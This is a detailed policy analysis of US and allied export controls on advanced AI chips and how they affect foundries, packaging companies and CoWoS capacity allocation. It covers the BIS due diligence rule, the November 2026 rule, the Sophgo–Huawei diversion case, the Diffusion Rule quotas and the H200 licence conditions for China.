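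When TSMC moves a wafer from its own fabrication plant to its own packaging line in Taiwan, the move is not a reexport and normally not a transfer. BIS appears to treat it as a transfer if TSMC instead sends bare dies to ASE in Kaohsiung, although the dies stay in Taiwan and one could argue that the end user has not changed, since Nvidia's eventual customer is the same. BIS's *License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* allows companies to send controlled chips to "private sector end users" for production or storage, and there would be little need to permit this if a contractor could never be an end user. Under a note in the direct product rules for chipmaking tools, producing a chip also includes assembling, testing and packaging it.

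Export controls can also apply to a bare die. The regulations presume that certain advanced logic chips are 3A090.a data-centre chips when a foundry or OSAT ships them. The ways to overcome that presumption depend on who designed the chip and who packages it.

Without the manufacturing exception, some dies would need a licence on the way to an OSAT's packaging line and again on the way out. The exception applies only if an approved or authorized designer designed any 3A090.a chip and no government other than the American one controls the company that receives it. The final customer must not be located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The sender must also account for the chips that enter and leave each facility and update the records at least every six months. The exception covers only the manufacturing stage, so the final sale needs its own legal basis.

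### A die from Taiwan, packaged in Malaysia and sold to Saudi Arabia

Suppose an approved American designer orders dies from TSMC in Tainan. TSMC sends them to a privately owned packaging company in Penang, which ships the finished accelerators to a Saudi company's data centre.

| Step | Status under the EAR | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes the dies in Tainan | Subject to the EAR through tools and software | No, because nothing has changed hands or left Taiwan |
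| TSMC ships the dies to Penang | Reexport to Malaysia | Yes, unless the manufacturing exception or the exclusion for American companies applies |
| The packager bonds the dies to HBM | Service | No |
| The packager sends the chips to a separate test company in Malaysia | In-country transfer | Yes, with the same exceptions |
| The packager ships accelerators to Saudi Arabia | Reexport to Country Group D:4 | Yes, with a presumption of approval |
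| The Saudi company sells the servers to another Saudi company | In-country transfer | Yes, unless the existing licence already covers it |
| The data centre rents computing power to a Chinese company | Possible restricted end use | Above a set amount of computing power |

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. BIS reviews applications case by case and, according to the National Law Review (2026), considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its officials cooperate on enforcement. The licence requirement does not apply if the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly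 reports on the parties, the product, its computing power and the quantity.

An OSAT in Malaysia is therefore at a legal disadvantage to one in Taiwan. If ASE packaged the same dies in Kaohsiung, the first licence in the table would not be needed. The manufacturing exception removes most of this difference for well-known designers, but not for a start-up that BIS has neither approved nor authorized. A foundry or OSAT needs a licence to ship such a designer's 3A090.a chips to any destination, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

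Whether the last shipment gets a licence depends heavily on the buyer. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS presumes approval for Saudi Arabia's country group. If the Saudi data centre belonged to a Chinese parent, BIS would generally presume denial. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) traces this rule on foreign subsidiaries to 2023 and says the suspension of the Diffusion Rule left companies unsure whether the subsidiary rule still applied. BIS confirmed in June 2026 that it did. Holland & Knight reports that BIS also reads the rule to cover a Chinese company that buys the chips and has them delivered to someone else.

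A company that has American permission may still need permission from the countries along the route. Under the BIS rules, complying with the EAR does not relieve a company of its obligations under foreign law. Malaysia has required a permit for the export or transshipment of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, and Taiwan may require one for the dies.

### What Taiwan can stop

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires exporters to obtain a permit for strategic high-tech commodities, which are listed goods with both military and civilian uses. The economics ministry's International Trade Administration issues the permits and keeps a list of foreign entities that require special caution. In June 2025 it added 601 entities to that list, including Huawei, the Chinese foundry SMIC and several of their subsidiaries. Taiwanese companies now need approval before they ship controlled goods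 to any of them.

The addition changed little for TSMC's most advanced chips, because the American rule of 2020 had already forced the company to stop supplying Huawei. It matters more for Taiwanese suppliers whose goods involve too little American technology to come under the EAR. It also lets Taiwan investigate and punish violations under its own law, without waiting for BIS.

Taiwan also restricts where its companies can take their technology. Its National Security Act makes it a crime to steal or leak trade secrets in "core key technologies" for the benefit of foreign powers. The government's first list of these technologies, published in 2023, includes chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below and wafer-level packaging for joining different kinds of chips. Companies need approval to invest in China or to make large investments elsewhere, and in 2025 the legislature gave the government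 more grounds to refuse large investments outside China. In late 2025 officials described a policy known as N-2, under which TSMC's overseas plants should stay two generations behind its plants in Taiwan.

Taiwan's N-2 rule concerns wafer processes, and it is not clear how officials would count generations of packaging. Taiwanese officials could still use investment approval to delay or attach conditions to CoWoS lines in Arizona. That gives Taiwan some influence over where TSMC's packaging capacity will be in 2029, but not over which customers get capacity in 2027.

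### Can Taiwan assign a packaging slot?

None of these laws lets a Taiwanese minister tell TSMC to package AMD's chips before Nvidia's. The Foreign Trade Act allows the government to suspend exports of particular goods in an emergency or a severe shortage. A suspension could keep accelerators in Taiwan, but TSMC would still decide whose accelerators to make.

Taiwan's government has stronger powers in emergencies. The mobilization law lets it requisition goods and facilities once the president has issued an emergency order because of war or a comparable crisis. Disease control law gave it similar powers in 2020. That January, the government banned exports of surgical masks, then requisitioned the output of domestic factories and rationed it to the public. The government has therefore taken over the distribution of a scarce product before, but it needed a specific statute and a public health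 emergency. A shortage of AI chips in peacetime does not obviously qualify under either law.

When carmakers ran short of chips in early 2021, Germany and other countries asked Taiwan for help. Taiwan's economics minister asked TSMC and other foundries to give car chips priority, and TSMC said it would do so if it could increase its capacity. Taiwan's government also owns about 6% of TSMC through a state fund and has a seat on the board. Informal pressure like this is probably Taiwan's most useful way to change allocation in peacetime, though TSMC can refuse or comply only in part.

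### South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands

South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands can all block exports of advanced chip technology from their own territory. South Korea licenses strategic goods and restricts transfers of "national core technology", so it has authority over Samsung's packaging plants and most of the world's HBM production. Japan and the Netherlands have no comparable share of accelerator packaging, and their influence comes mainly from chipmaking tools and materials. None of the three claims authority over foreign-made chips nearly as broadly as the United States does. Japan can control the sale of a Japanese tool to a packager in Penang, for example, but it does not normally license the chips that the packager makes with it.

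South Korea and Japan have broad powers to order deliveries. Under South Korea's Price Stabilization Act, the government can instruct companies on production and supply for up to five months when a shortage threatens the economy. It used the act for masks in 2020 and for urea solution, which diesel lorries need, in 2021. In March 2020, Japan used a 1973 emergency law to instruct mask suppliers to sell to the state, which sent the masks to Hokkaido. Lawmakers wrote both statutes with everyday goods in mind. To apply them to accelerators, a government would have to argue that an AI developer's shortage is a national economic emergency.

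The Netherlands came closest to using such a law on a chip company. In September 2025 its economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952 against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker. His order let him block or reverse company decisions that might endanger supplies. China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan, which handled about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe, and carmakers soon warned of stoppages. The minister had authority over the headquarters but could not make the Dongguan plant ship anything. He suspended the order that November, after China began allowing exports again.

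Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, so its case is only a rough guide to accelerators. But its supply chain had the same weakness. Wafers from several plants depended on packaging in one country, and that country's government could stop deliveries within days.

### What BIS can obtain by refusing

Like the other policy levers, American export law leaves the allocation of packaging capacity to TSMC. If BIS refuses a licence for one designer's chips, TSMC still decides how to use the freed slots.

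BIS can, however, bargain with a company that badly wants a licence, which may accept conditions about its other customers. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register makes certain exports to China conditional on a commitment that foundry capacity for American users will not be diverted to produce them. An exporter can avoid the condition by giving up the Chinese sale, and it then has no obligation to American customers under that rule. Ordering a company to deliver requires a different kind of law, such as the one behind rated orders in the United States, and such an order is hard to enforce against a plant in Taiwan.

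### Allied objections and the American justification

Allies have objected to this kind of jurisdiction for decades. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to equipment that European companies made under American licences. The European Community protested that this violated international law. France then ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of an American company, to deliver compressors despite the American ban. The subsidiary obeyed, and the Commerce Department cut it off from American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

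Recent objections have been less dramatic. Morrison Foerster mentions that US partners and allies, as well as industry, protested the Diffusion Rule before BIS abandoned it in May 2025. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern in South Korea that the November rule will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies, because BIS sharply narrowed a fast route for handling orders from designers in third countries. This complaint is more about lost business than sovereignty, but the two are related because a regulator in Washington changed which customers a Korean plant can easily serve.

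BIS bases its case on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, arguing in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that the act's purpose includes restricting the products of American technology when they could undermine national security. It says that foreign manufacturers make many advanced chips with American tools, and that China could use such chips for weapons design and mass surveillance. It adds that the direct product rules target specific combinations of items, destinations and users. That last argument was stronger in 2024, when the rule for advanced chips did not yet cover every destination, although BIS still requires licences for only some shipments.

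BIS combines legal claims with bargaining. For one class of lithography equipment, it claims authority over foreign machines with any amount of controlled American content, unless the exporting country has put the equipment on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, according to a footnote in the BIS rules. An ally can therefore regain control over its own exports by adopting a similar restriction. In its rule of November 2026, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system.

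The American claim to jurisdiction seems most reasonable when a chip made with American tools is going to a Chinese military laboratory. It is harder to defend when the designer, packager and buyer are all in allied countries whose governments don't object to the sale. This distinction matters less to TSMC than its dependence on American tools, software and customers. If Taiwan ever ordered TSMC to deliver accelerators that BIS had refused to license, the company would have to disobey one government or the other, as Dresser France did, and it would have far more to lose by disobeying Washington.

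## Screening whose chips may be made and packaged

Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries and packaging companies to treat most advanced logic chips as controlled AI chips until a company that BIS trusts vouches for them. This rule affects packagers more directly than any other American export rule, because whether a die needs a licence can depend on what the finished package contains. BIS wrote the rule after TSMC had, apparently unknowingly, made millions of AI dies for Huawei.

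### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, and found a compute die that TSMC had made. TSMC had already matched the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

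The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, citing government officials, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly 3 million. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, uses two such dies, so these estimates imply enough for 1 million to 1.5 million accelerators. Industry sources told the think tank that about a quarter of 910Cs failed during packaging, which would leave roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million.

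TSMC made the dies but apparently did not package them, so it never handled the finished accelerator. A Chinese company could legally order a less powerful chip on the same 7-nanometre process, and TSMC relied heavily on what the customer told it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised foundries to be suspicious of a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but a bare die has no HBM attached. BIS also found that contracts could forbid a foundry from examining a customer's design file, and that even with the file, a foundry might struggle to work out how fast the chip would be. BIS decided to rely on facts that companies could check more easily. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packager.

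The American government responded in November 2024, when the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below. In January 2025 the department added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American-controlled goods. It also issued the due diligence rule that month. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more.

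### The test for a foundry or packager

The rule covers "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits". These are logic chips that a foundry makes at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. A foundry or OSAT that wants to ship one works through these steps:

1. It presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that someone designed or marketed it for data centres.
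2. It checks who designed the chip. An approved or authorized designer can end the presumption by attesting that the chip falls below the 3A090.a thresholds.
3. If that route is not available, the foundry can package the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirm that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
4. An approved OSAT that packages the die can give the same confirmation.
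5. If none of these routes works, the company treats the chip as 3A090.a and checks whether the destination or customer requires a licence.

The reference to data centres in the first step lowers the threshold. 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and data-centre chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have enough computing power per square millimetre. Without the presumption, a customer could claim the higher threshold by saying the chip was for cars.

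JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the designer's attestation as a statement that the chip is below the thresholds. Nvidia doesn't need this attestation for its best accelerators, which are openly 3A090.a chips and follow the ordinary licence rules. The presumption is meant for chips that a customer has described as less powerful than 3A090.a chips.

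The transistor limit depends on the shipping date and on whether the package contains HBM:

| Shipping date | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| From 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| From 2029 | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The higher limits accommodate ordinary processors, which gain transistors with each generation. BIS did not raise the limit for packages with HBM, presumably because few products other than AI accelerators need memory that fast.

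The company estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of the manufacturing process by the area of each die, then adding up the dies. The estimate is usually too high, because designers rarely fill a die as densely as the process allows. Nvidia's A100, for example, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At 90 million per square millimetre, a reasonable figure for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, the formula gives about 74 billion. Overestimating makes the screening more cautious, and adding up the dies catches a customer who orders several small ones to combine later.

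But a chip below the limit can still be powerful. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres. At an assumed density of 140 million transistors per square millimetre, a smaller chip with the same architecture could cover about 214 square millimetres before it reached 30 billion transistors. Its TPP would be about 4,200, well above the lower threshold for data-centre chips. The chip would still fall under 3A090.a, since passing the transistor test only removes the presumption, but the foundry would again need other evidence to recognize it. An evader would need nearly four of these chips to match one H100, and would have to connect them outside the package, where communication is slower.

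### Approved and authorized designers

The January 2025 list of approved designers has 33 names. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, as well as less obvious companies such as Boeing and the payments company Block. MediaTek, Infineon, Sony and several other foreign companies are also on the list.

The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from several US agencies, decides which companies can join. Its criteria include a company's compliance history, ownership, location and ability to prevent diversion. For the first list it also considered whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips, which favours established companies over start-ups. A company cannot join if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that such companies could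 be pressured to give foundries false information.

The approved OSATs go through a similar review, and companies headquartered in D:5 countries are again barred, which excludes JCET, China's largest packaging company. When an approved OSAT confirms a transistor count, the foundry can rely on it, so BIS is in effect using 24 companies to check each other's customers.

An authorized designer has not been reviewed by the committee. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which include most American allies, and neither it nor its ultimate parent may be in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also give the foundry information, which the foundry passes on to BIS. Authorized status was probably the easiest part of the system to abuse at first, because a front company with an address in an eligible place and well-hidden owners could get it without any government review.

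BIS tries to reduce that risk through reporting. Each quarter, a foundry that makes 3A090.a chips for authorized designers must report the designer's details, the products and the quantities sold. It also submits a questionnaire about the designer, with questions such as whether a freight company appears as the final destination or whether someone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" is a red flag that the foundry has to investigate before it proceeds. (In a shortage it may be hard to distinguish a suspicious customer who overpays from an honest one who badly wants chips.)

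Foundries do not have to file these reports for approved designers. As a result, BIS gets regular figures on small designers' chips but not on Nvidia's, Broadcom's or AMD's, and it cannot use the reports to see how TSMC divides most of its CoWoS output.

Authorized status was also meant to be temporary. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a designer originally had to apply for approval to keep it after 13 April 2026, and would lose it 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026, partly to give the bureau more time to process applications.

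If the 180 days run from each company's application, a designer that applied on 1 September 2026 would lose its status at the end of February 2027, while one that waited until 31 December would keep it until the end of June. A company that expects a slow review therefore has a reason to apply late, and BIS may receive many applications this month. A designer still waiting when its 180 days end would be neither approved nor authorized.

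### Two hypothetical chips

Suppose two companies in Singapore each order a chip on a process with 90 million transistors per square millimetre and hire ASE, an approved OSAT, to package it. The first has local owners and is ordering a driver-assistance chip. The second has a Chinese parent and is ordering an AI accelerator, but tells TSMC that the die is a video processor. Neither company is on the approved list, and neither can be authorized, because Singapore is outside the qualifying country groups.

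| | Driver-assistance chip | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | One, 250 square millimetres | Two, 300 square millimetres each |
| HBM in the package | No | Yes |
| Estimated transistors | 22.5 billion | 27 billion per die, 54 billion in total |
| Designer's attestation | Not available | Not available |
| ASE's confirmation | Possible, below 30 billion | Not possible, above 30 billion |
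| Result under the 2025 rule | The presumption ends | Still presumed 3A090.a |

Each of the second company's dies is far below the old warning level of 50 billion transistors, so TSMC might have shipped them without questions in 2024. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC has to find out what the finished package will contain. ASE would see two dies and several HBM stacks and could not truthfully confirm the transistor count. TSMC would then need a licence because of the Chinese parent, and BIS would normally refuse it.

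The driver-assistance company could exceed the transistor limit if it made a larger chip. A die of 370 square millimetres would count as 33.3 billion transistors, which is over the limit for 2026 but would be acceptable from January 2027 as long as the package had no HBM.

The 2025 rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders too. Sophgo was headquartered in China, so TSMC could not have relied on the company's own statement about the die. TSMC would have had to package the dies itself or get confirmation from an approved OSAT, and Huawei needed the dies packaged with HBM. The rule is weaker if an OSAT lies, or if a customer hides its ownership well enough to become authorized.

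### The missing licence requirement

Much of the 2025 rule's effect depended on another rule. The presumption determines how a foundry classifies a chip, but a 3A090.a chip needs a licence only if another provision requires one for that shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, but abandoned that rule in May 2025.

After that, a foundry could presume that a die fell under 3A090.a and still conclude that it could send the die to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence. The separate rule on companies with Chinese parents should have covered the accelerator in the example, but companies were unsure until June 2026 whether the rule still applied. Either way, it would not have covered an independent designer with no known Chinese owner.

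Some press reports went further and said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had revoked the due diligence rule. That is hard to reconcile with April 2026, when BIS extended the rule's deadline, described its presumption and said it expected more companies to apply for approval. BIS's web page on the November 2026 changes lists only the AI Diffusion Rule as rescinded.

Members of Congress raised the issue in letters in June and August 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, replied that no loophole existed. His reply was reasonable for companies with a known Chinese parent, since the rule on such companies already required a licence. It is less convincing for front companies, because a foundry that does not know about the parent has no reason to apply for one. Three months after the second letter, BIS added a licence requirement that does not depend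 on the destination or on finding a Chinese parent.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, best known for its controls on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, also changed the test for foundries and packagers in two ways. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) presents these changes as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from having their own chip designs made at foreign foundries. 이 describes the targets as Chinese companies that use shell companies in third countries.

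The first change is a worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized. For these designers, it replaces what the due diligence rule lost when BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli companies are affected immediately, because Israel is outside the country groups whose designers can be authorized. If the committee has not approved an Israeli start-up, the start-up's foundry needs a licence to ship its 3A090.a chips even to Germany.

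The second change applies to designers in certain countries. A foundry that packages their chips itself, or an approved OSAT, can no longer overcome the presumption by confirming the transistor count. Instead, the designer generally has to be approved or authorized.

Accounts of the rule differ on which countries are affected. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus the five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, for which BIS added licence requirements in the same rule. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) mentions only the three groups, citing the rule's preamble. The rule's opening summary supports the longer list, because it refers to designers in destinations that face a licence requirement for advanced AI chips, and all five countries now do.

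Israel's position is less clear. It belongs to D:4, but when BIS introduced the licence requirement for that group in 2023, it exempted Israel and a few other partners. Israeli designers lose the packager routes if the new provision covers all of D:4, but they may keep them if it follows the licence requirement, as the summary suggests. The difference matters to an Israeli company whose chip is well below the 3A090.a threshold and that has never had a reason to seek approval.

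The designer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters both matter, so National Law Review advises foundries and OSATs to recheck their customers on both. A design company in Penang with a German parent could lose the packager routes, and so could one in Munich with a Malaysian parent.

Under the longer list, ASE can still confirm that the Singaporean driver-assistance company's chip has 22.5 billion transistors, but this no longer ends the presumption. The company cannot become authorized without moving its headquarters, so it has to apply for approval. In 2025, BIS described that process as one for designers that plan to make 3A090.a chips, which this company does not plan to do. Until its application is decided, its foundry may have to treat the company's car chip as a data-centre accelerator.

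It is also unclear how few transistors a chip must have to avoid these rules. The Vanguard USA quotes part of the new text as a presumption about logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, but adds that the chips must meet transistor-count criteria. If those criteria set a minimum, most phone chips should fall below it. Xiaomi's first 3-nanometre phone processor, for example, has 19 billion transistors. If the criteria only describe the packager routes that remain for other designers, even a small Chinese phone chip would need a licence, since a Chinese designer can be neither approved nor authorized.

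### TSMC's shipment holds and the complaints from industry

TSMC seems to have prepared for the stricter reading. It held several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by Tom's Hardware and The Vanguard USA. TSMC has not confirmed this, and the reports don't give the number of shipments or the length of the delay. An anonymous source told Nikkei that the rule affected phone processors, self-driving chips and other consumer products as well as data-centre chips.

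A temporary hold would be a natural response to the timetable. BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. In 2025 companies had 15 days between the rule's effective date and its compliance date. Morrison Foerster mentions a 30-day grace period for qualifying shipments already in transit, but that would not help with wafers still inside a plant. If making a wafer takes about four months, TSMC started many of the affected chips in July or August, when a packager's confirmation was still enough.

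The same source predicted that the rule would delay many chip developers worldwide and hurt start-ups in Asia. Korean companies are worried about the narrowing of the approved-OSAT route, which is also the fast route. Holland & Knight expects a significant compliance burden throughout the supply chain. Paperwork may hurt a small designer less than missing a production date while it waits for approval.

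BIS answered some of these complaints in advance. In 2025 it said companies had asked for clearer guidance on how to check a chip, and that fixed criteria such as the manufacturing process and transistor count provided that guidance. It also argued that the reporting burden would be small because only a few foundries can make 3A090.a chips. Companies apply by requesting an advisory opinion, and BIS estimated that the April 2026 extension would bring 75 additional requests, at about half an hour each. It expected 20 more approved designers and 385 extra hours of related paperwork, or about 19 hours per designer.

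These estimates seem low for a company that must document its ownership and compliance procedures, and they do not include the cost of waiting. In 2025 BIS told companies that an unsuccessful application would not trigger any new licence requirement. That assurance has also lost some of its value, because since November 2026 a company that fails to win approval and cannot be authorized has needed a licence for every 3A090.a chip that its foundry ships.

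The objections are strongest for small chips. After what happened with Sophgo, an AI accelerator from an unknown designer deserves a careful check, and a delay of a few months may be acceptable. Requiring the same check for a phone chip with 15 billion transistors and no HBM does much less for security, since ASE or TSMC can already see the package's contents. BIS could reduce the damage by restoring the packager routes for chips well below the limit. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

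### Who gets the capacity of excluded customers

Screening under the due diligence rule does little to change how TSMC divides CoWoS capacity among its main customers. Nvidia, Broadcom, MediaTek, AMD and Amazon are all approved, so none of them loses a slot, and approval does not entitle them to one.

Excluding Sophgo did not free much capacity for these companies either. If a wafer yields about 60 good Ascend dies, 2 to 3 million dies took 33,000 to 50,000 wafers. TSMC shipped the equivalent of about 13 million 300-millimetre wafers in 2024 alone. The Ascend wafers were also made on a 7-nanometre process, while the main accelerator families are moving to 3 nanometres. The dies apparently never used TSMC's packaging lines.

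The rule has had a clearer effect on which company does the packaging. In February 2025 the trade press reported that TSMC had told Chinese designers it would stop shipping their chips at 16 nanometres and below unless an approved OSAT packaged them. Designers that had used Chinese packagers had to move their orders to companies such as ASE or Amkor. The November 2026 rule could take much of this work away from those companies, because an approved OSAT can no longer clear a chip for a Chinese designer. Some of the freed lines could serve other customers, but a line for phone chips cannot simply switch to joining compute dies and HBM.

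Start-ups could lose slots even if BIS eventually approves them. Suppose TSMC has reserved March packaging capacity for a new accelerator company that is still waiting for the committee's decision in February. TSMC has little reason to leave an expensive line idle, so it may give the slot to a large customer with finished dies and memory, and the start-up may have to wait for the next free one. Screening would then shift capacity, mostly towards companies that were on the list from the beginning, although no official has decided that they need it more.

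BIS could try to use the lists to shift packaging capacity between designers. If it removed a large designer, foundries would need a licence for that company's 3A090.a chips everywhere unless the company qualified as authorized. TSMC might then give some of the company's packaging slots to competitors. But the committee's published criteria concern compliance and the risk of diversion, and a company removed for using too much capacity would have good grounds to object. BIS also could not control which competitors received the slots.

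## Quotas and supply conditions in chip export licences

BIS can limit how many accelerators one market receives, or it can license sales to one market only if the exporter keeps another well supplied. Either approach might free packaging capacity for favoured buyers, but only indirectly, because the limits apply to finished chips. For that to happen, a designer that expects to sell less in China has to change its orders at TSMC, and buyers in the favoured country have to want the chips TSMC makes instead. BIS wrote national quotas into the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 but never enforced them. A year later it attached supply conditions to sales of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to China.

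### The country quotas of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). Exporters could ship advanced chips almost freely to a small group of low-risk countries, but effectively could not ship them to embargoed countries such as China. For all other countries, including India and Saudi Arabia, BIS would approve exports up to a limit.

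That limit was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 49,900 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same limit would have allowed about 21,900 B200s. As chips improved, a country would have reached the limit with fewer packages.

BIS planned to add up the TPP it licensed for each country and refuse applications once the total reached the limit. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's quota. Data-centre operators that BIS had vetted had separate allowances. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that "national" operators had a limit for each country, while "universal" operators faced restrictions on where they could place computing power. By the end of 2027, a national operator could have had the equivalent of about 320,000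 H100s in one country, more than six times the country's general quota.

The restrictions on universal operators came closest to reserving chips for the United States. An American cloud company with this status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the low-risk countries, and no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. A company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could have put at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia, and could have added more there only by expanding elsewhere too.

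The national quotas would have had little effect on packaging. At about 16 B200s per wafer, a country's full quota of 21,900 would have needed fewer than 1,400 wafers, which is less than half a day of TSMC's average CoWoS output in 2026. If 100 countries had used their full quotas, they would have needed about 137,000 wafers over three years. The limits mattered mainly to the few countries that wanted much larger data centres. Nvidia could have sold the chips those countries couldn't buy to other customers, since it had more orders than it could fill.

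Several prominent American technology firms criticized the rule, though some AI companies supported it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (2025) lists the bureau's reasons: the burden on industry, the anger of countries it had placed in the second tier, and harm to American innovation. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 without applying the quotas, so there is no evidence of how exporters would have responded to them.

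### The conditions for selling an H200 to China

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, set the terms. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that fall below two limits and are bound for China or Macau.

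| Accelerator | TPP (must be below 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (must be below 6,500) | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The chips must ship from the United States, although TSMC makes them in Taiwan. BIS still presumes denial for H200s shipped directly from Taiwan to China. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States, and routing the chips through the country also allows the government to collect a 25% tariff. Other conditions concern military users, the buyer's security and remote access.

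The exporter has to certify three things about supply:

- **No delay.** It will not fill the Chinese order if that would delay any existing or new order from an American customer, for use in the United States, for any of its advanced chips. The certificate takes "normal lead times" into account.
- **No diversion.** The Chinese order will not take global foundry capacity that would otherwise make chips on a similar or more advanced node for users in the United States.
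- **The 50% limit.** The total computing power of the product exported to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received for use at home.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies a presumption of denial if the exporter neither provides the certificate nor promises to provide it before export. BIS can also refuse an application that meets every condition. It said it would routinely check the certificates. It expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application, which is too little time for a company to document a year of foundry allocations.

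### Working out the 50% limit

The limit applies separately to each product. It compares total exports to China with all American shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application. Since every H200 has the same TPP, Nvidia can simply count chips:

maximum exports to China = 0.5 × H200s shipped to American users so far

Nvidia has not published the American total, so the table uses assumed totals. It also assumes 29 H200s per CoWoS wafer, a common industry estimate, and compares the result with TSMC's average capacity of 106,000 wafers a month in 2026.

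| H200s shipped to American users | Maximum for China | Packaging wafers for China | Share of a year's CoWoS output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 250,000 | 8,600 | 0.7% |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 17,200 | 1.4% |
| 2 million | 1 million | 34,500 | 2.7% |

A limit of 50% of US shipments lets China have up to a third of the two countries' combined total. Because past US shipments count, China's share of current production can be much higher. Suppose Nvidia shipped 900,000 H200s to American users in 2024 and 2025, and another 100,000 in 2026 before it applied. It could then make 500,000 for China in 2026, five times as many as for the United States that year, and stay within the limit.

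The limit would work better for a new product. If BIS allowed a chip to go to China from the month of its American launch, the designer would have to deliver two in the United States for each one it exported. For a chip near the end of its life, past American sales create an allowance that the designer can fill entirely from new production. Nvidia had largely wound down production of Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, when the rule appeared.

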